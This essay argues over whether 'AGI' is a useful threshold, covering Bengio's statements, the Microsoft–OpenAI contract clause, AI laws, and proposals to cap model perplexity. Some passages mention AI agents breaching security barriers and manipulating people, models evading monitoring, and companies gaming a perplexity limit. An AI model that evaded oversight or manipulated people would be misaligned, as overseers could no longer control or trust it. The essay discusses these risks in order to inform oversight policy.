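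The alarm would have to be sensitive. If evaluators had waited for a five-point rise on the Epoch index before retesting, they would have missed GPT-6 Astra, which rose by only four points despite its leap in hacking ability. But retesting after every small rise would take a lot of money and staff. A reasonable compromise would be to run a few cheap tests of the most dangerous abilities on every new model, and save the full set for models that do unexpectedly well on those tests or on the general index. Evaluators would still need to watch how people use the models, because neither set of tests will cover a harm that nobody has imagined.

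## What experts, contracts and laws have done with the word AGI

Evaluators can do their work without the word AGI, but AI companies have made AGI their goal, and for years it was a term in one of the industry's most valuable contracts. If the word is as meaningless as Bengio said in New Delhi, people who depend on it should run into trouble. Bengio himself relied on the word before the summit and kept using it afterwards.

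### Bengio before and after New Delhi

In September 2025, Bengio spoke to the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that watches for threats to the financial system. His slides, *The future of AI* (Bengio, 2025), defined AGI as at least human level on all cognitive tasks and put its economic value at around $14 trillion. He also listed the "main gaps to AGI": reasoning, which still had some incoherences but had made outstanding progress; planning and autonomy, which were worse than people's but improving exponentially; and robotics.

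This treats AGI as a destination a measurable distance away, a picture he asked the public to drop five months later. But parts of his New Delhi argument already appear here. He noted that control of a body was "not necessary to cause major harm", since AI could help with weapons or manipulation without one. A system could therefore have a large gap on his list and still be dangerous.

His forecast was also narrower than it looks. He expected human-level agency within five years by extending METR's time horizons, which were then doubling every seven months. At that rate, the horizon would grow about 380-fold in five years, from roughly one hour in early 2025 to 380 hours, or more than two months of full-time work. That would be remarkable, but it is only one ability, measured mostly on software. Progress was then faster than the trend he extended. Doubling every seven months would have given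 about 3 hours by February 2026, when METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours.

Two months after the summit, Bengio warned in an interview with Rob Wiblin that a small group could use AI to build a worldwide dictatorship, "especially if we achieve AGI or superintelligence" (80,000 Hours, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*). He thought this was probably more likely than losing control of AI by accident, partly because he now sees a technical way to prevent accidents. The generality implied by "AGI" matters more for this threat than for a single cyberattack, because a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow would need AI for surveillance, persuasion and weapons together.

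His most urgent request to AI companies in that interview was that they not use an untrusted AI system to design the next generation of systems. A company can apply that rule today without defining AGI or deciding how close its model is to human level.

By September, Bengio was warning that humanity is "losing control" of AI. In an AFP interview published by BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), he described agents that could get through security barriers and enter any company, and AI that persuades people to act in ways that suit it. He gave the destruction of humanity as an extreme case, but said shutting down a banking system would also be very serious. In November, he also warned CBS News of "huge dangers".

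Bengio has largely kept to his New Delhi position. When he warns about present danger, he talks about what AI can do, and he saves "AGI" for a distant possibility. But anyone who says "if we achieve AGI" expects listeners to understand roughly what that means, so "kind of meaningless" was stronger than his own usage supports.

### Hassabis and LeCun

Demis Hassabis and Yann LeCun also spoke about AGI at the summit. Hassabis's company is Google DeepMind, whose stated goal is AGI. He also called AI jagged, but he described this as a fault that developers still have to fix, and he reportedly expected AGI in about five to eight years.

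LeCun, who now chairs the company AMI Labs, called the obsession with AGI overhyped. Panda quotes him as wanting to build "an amplifier for human intelligence" instead of an entity that surpasses it, although he accepted that AI would surpass human intelligence at some point. He described language models as mostly information retrieval systems, "except for a few domains", and said they lack the world models that human-level reasoning requires. A world model is an internal picture of how things work that a system could use to predict the results of its actions.

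Hassabis, LeCun and Bengio all thought AI's abilities were uneven. Hassabis saw this as part of what separates current AI from AGI, and LeCun saw it as a sign that language models are the wrong route. Bengio concluded that people should stop using AGI to judge danger. These views conflict less than the headlines suggested, because AGI could arrive when Hassabis expects and by the route LeCun favors, and Bengio would still be right that people shouldn't judge danger by it before then.

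LeCun's description of language models has held up least well. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased model in November to prove the Riemann hypothesis. There was no known proof for the model to retrieve. LeCun could reply that mathematics is one of his "few domains", but there are now more than a few. His preference for amplifying people over replacing them doesn't depend on any of this.

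### The "AGI era"

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. At a press briefing beforehand, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and then said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Four days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived".

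Brockman was launching a product, and Huang's company, Nvidia, is a major partner of OpenAI and makes the chips that AI companies buy to build such products. Their commercial interests don't make them wrong, but they are a reason to ask what evidence the two men gave. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) points out that neither named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

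ARC Prize, whose puzzles Brockman had cited, called Astra meaningful progress but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He doubts there will ever be a single test for AGI, because of the "general" in its name. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who made the term popular, had been using Astra and told Musser that everything it did he could do himself, though more slowly. He also called the human level "an arbitrary point".

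Gary Marcus answered Huang with a test he had earlier proposed with the policy researcher Miles Brundage. It has ten very different tasks, and the two agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. One task is turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form a computer can check, which Astra has done for at least one major result. This is a far better claim than Huang's because it can be proved false. It still has the weakness Bengio complained about. There are 56 ways to pass at least eight of the ten tasks, so two systems could both qualify while failing at different things, and passing wouldn't show whether either could break into a bank.

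AGI Society raises the further difficulty of deciding what counts as the system. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had found the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. People who credit "AI" with both achievements are combining the strengths of two systems, only one of which a buyer of Astra gets.

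Brockman's announcement had no obvious effect, and nobody had to do anything because of the AGI label. By contrast, the "Critical" cybersecurity rating that OpenAI confirmed for the same model that week had a written definition and had already led to tighter security. Siegler, a technology writer who does not campaign for AI safety, doubts, much as Bengio does, that there will be a single moment when AI changes everything.

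### What researchers say when someone asks them

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics, as part of a report on the future of AI research. Asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% answered unlikely or very unlikely. Their answers don't show when they expected AGI, because someone who expected it in three years from a new method would also have answered "unlikely". Many readers still took the result as a forecast that AGI was far away.

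An older survey shows how much the wording can matter. In late 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals when machines would overtake people. They used two descriptions:

- Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
- For any occupation, machines could be built to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers.

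The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do every occupation only by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, yet it was 69 years later. The forecasts are now out of date, since the researchers answered before any of the models that matter in 2026 were released. The inconsistency is still instructive because the respondents were experts and both questions described the milestone more exactly than the word "AGI" does.

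### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

An unclear term causes more trouble in a contract than in a survey, because the parties can lose money over what it means. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and had a licence to use its technology. OpenAI long said on its website that the licence covered only technology from before AGI, and that OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. This was meant to stop any one investor from controlling the most powerful systems. It also meant that OpenAI could end much of Microsoft's benefit by declaring that it had built AGI, which has no agreed definition.

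The companies tried to fix this more than once. The Information reported in December 2024 that they had privately agreed in 2023 on a financial definition, under which AGI would be a system that could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits can be measured, but they have little to do with intelligence. A narrow system that designed profitable drugs could meet the definition, while one that matched people at everything would fall short if competition kept its price low.

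In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This procedure replaced the companies' earlier definition and left the panel to decide what counts as AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 even if AGI came first, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would last only until the panel agreed that AGI had arrived.

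They have since changed the agreement again. At the September briefing, Brockman said that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger, which probably explains why he could be so relaxed about the word. When declaring AGI could still affect a contract, a remark about an "AGI era" might have quickly raised legal questions.

This is good evidence for Bengio's complaint from outside the discussion of risk. Two rich companies with able lawyers had strong reasons to make the term precise, but they eventually removed it. That doesn't prove that nobody could write a workable definition, because either company might have preferred certainty about its income to any definition, however good.

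### Laws without the word

Legislators have mostly avoided the problem by writing laws that apply whether or not a model counts as AGI. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", which need not match people at anything. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

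Computing power is easy to write into a law because a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it doesn't directly measure what a model can do. As developers learn to get more from the same amount of computing, a fixed threshold can exclude models as capable as the ones it was written to cover.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. The bill, which has not become law, would also pause advanced AI development and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Without the list of traits, the ban would have the same flaw as waiting for an AGI moment, because prosecutors would have to show that a system had crossed a threshold nobody can locate, perhaps after it was too late to act.

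A list of traits has the opposite problem, because it can cover AI that already exists. Reason magazine raised this objection to the bill in the title of its article, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Since AI abilities are uneven, a current model may well have one of the traits expected of a superintelligence while being nowhere near the rest. Supporters might say the list is meant to cover such models. Bengio's argument offers them some support, because he thinks one dangerous ability is enough to worry about, but a trait that isn't dangerous by itself would be a poor reason to ban a product. In November, Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, which is a single activity that an inspector could look for.

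### A limit on how well models predict text

The latest proposal for a single threshold comes from OpenAI. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed on 22 November that AI developers compare their models by perplexity. The timing was deliberate. According to Kahn, METR's report on faster research at Anthropic and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had alarmed many researchers, and calls to slow down were growing more urgent.

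Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text it hasn't seen. Suppose a model gives the correct word probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in three predictions. The geometric mean of these is 1/4, and perplexity is the inverse of that, or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. Pretraining loss, the other term in this debate, is the natural logarithm of perplexity, about 1.39 in this example, and lower is better for both.

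Pachocki argues that modern AI looks like a collection of separate techniques but mostly uses the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. If that is right, a better predictor should be better at many things, and a single number could track them all. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, agrees that falling loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. Developers would adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and would cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

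On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Brockman had welcomed reporters to the AGI era in September, but the suggested measure for a limit that rival companies could share was perplexity.

Unlike AGI, it has an exact definition. It also reflects gains in efficiency, which computing power does not; *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes someone at METR making this point. Most benchmarks stop being useful once models get nearly full marks, but it does not.

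Pachocki also named four difficulties with limiting pre-training perplexity, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) list in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare, perplexity is only distantly related to any test people could use to decide what to do, it doesn't measure progress outside pre-training, and nobody knows how low it can go.

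Perplexity scores are hard to compare partly because models read text in tokens, and companies divide text into tokens differently. If a model has a perplexity of 4 on tokens four characters long, a model that predicts the same text equally well in eight-character tokens will have a perplexity of 16. Companies could solve this by measuring per character, but they would also have to agree on which text to use.

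Larsen and colleagues add that a company could cheat. It could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, and that model would be bad at predicting ordinary text. Suppose words with a Z make up 0.5% of the test, and the model gives each of them a probability 100,000 times too low. Its loss rises by 0.005 × ln(100,000), or about 0.06, and its perplexity by about 6%. This gives the company some room under the limit, while its customers lose only words with a Z. Larsen and colleagues still think a simple limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down.

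### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss figures and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first being that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives the comparison he used in *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). It compares old OpenAI models using Anthropic's scores for overall capability.

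| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit set between these losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Large differences between models may not show up in the loss, just as they may not show up in an average score.

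The second drawback Kaplan raises is that changes to training can make the loss look worse without weakening the model, so companies could evade a limit with almost no downside. The third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Anthropic has a stake in the matter, because it competes with OpenAI and would have to live under any limit. The o3 comparison is still persuasive because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

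Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied downloadable reasoning models. Among models with the same perplexity before further training, scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as the best scores did overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the best models would otherwise gain 10 points a year, they would still gain about 5 under a limit that left some kinds of training alone. Ivanov is unsure whether this applies to the leading companies' models. The true figure under a limit could well be higher, because companies would move money and staff to the unrestricted kinds of training.

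### One limit or several

Kaplan would keep watching loss but also measure models' overall capability after training, how well they evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Bengio wanted scientists to test abilities like evading monitoring and doing AI research separately. Lorica similarly wants to track how much of the work of building models AI does, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

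More measures would be harder to cheat, but they would also be harder to agree on. If each of four limits had an independent 90% chance of being acceptable to every major company, the chance that they would accept all four would be 0.9⁴, or 66%. Each limit would also need its own tests and inspectors, and companies would argue about borderline results for each one. A single number is easier to explain to a minister, and an outside inspector could check it in one session with a secret text. That simplicity matters a lot for rivals who don't trust each other, even if the number is only a rough guide to danger.

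AGI offers much less of this advantage than it seems to. An inspector couldn't check whether a system had reached it, and even Microsoft and OpenAI couldn't keep the term in a contract between the two of them. It seems like a limit companies and governments could agree to stay below because the term is simple and almost everyone has heard of it. A limit on perplexity would be crude, but the companies would at least know when one of them had crossed it.
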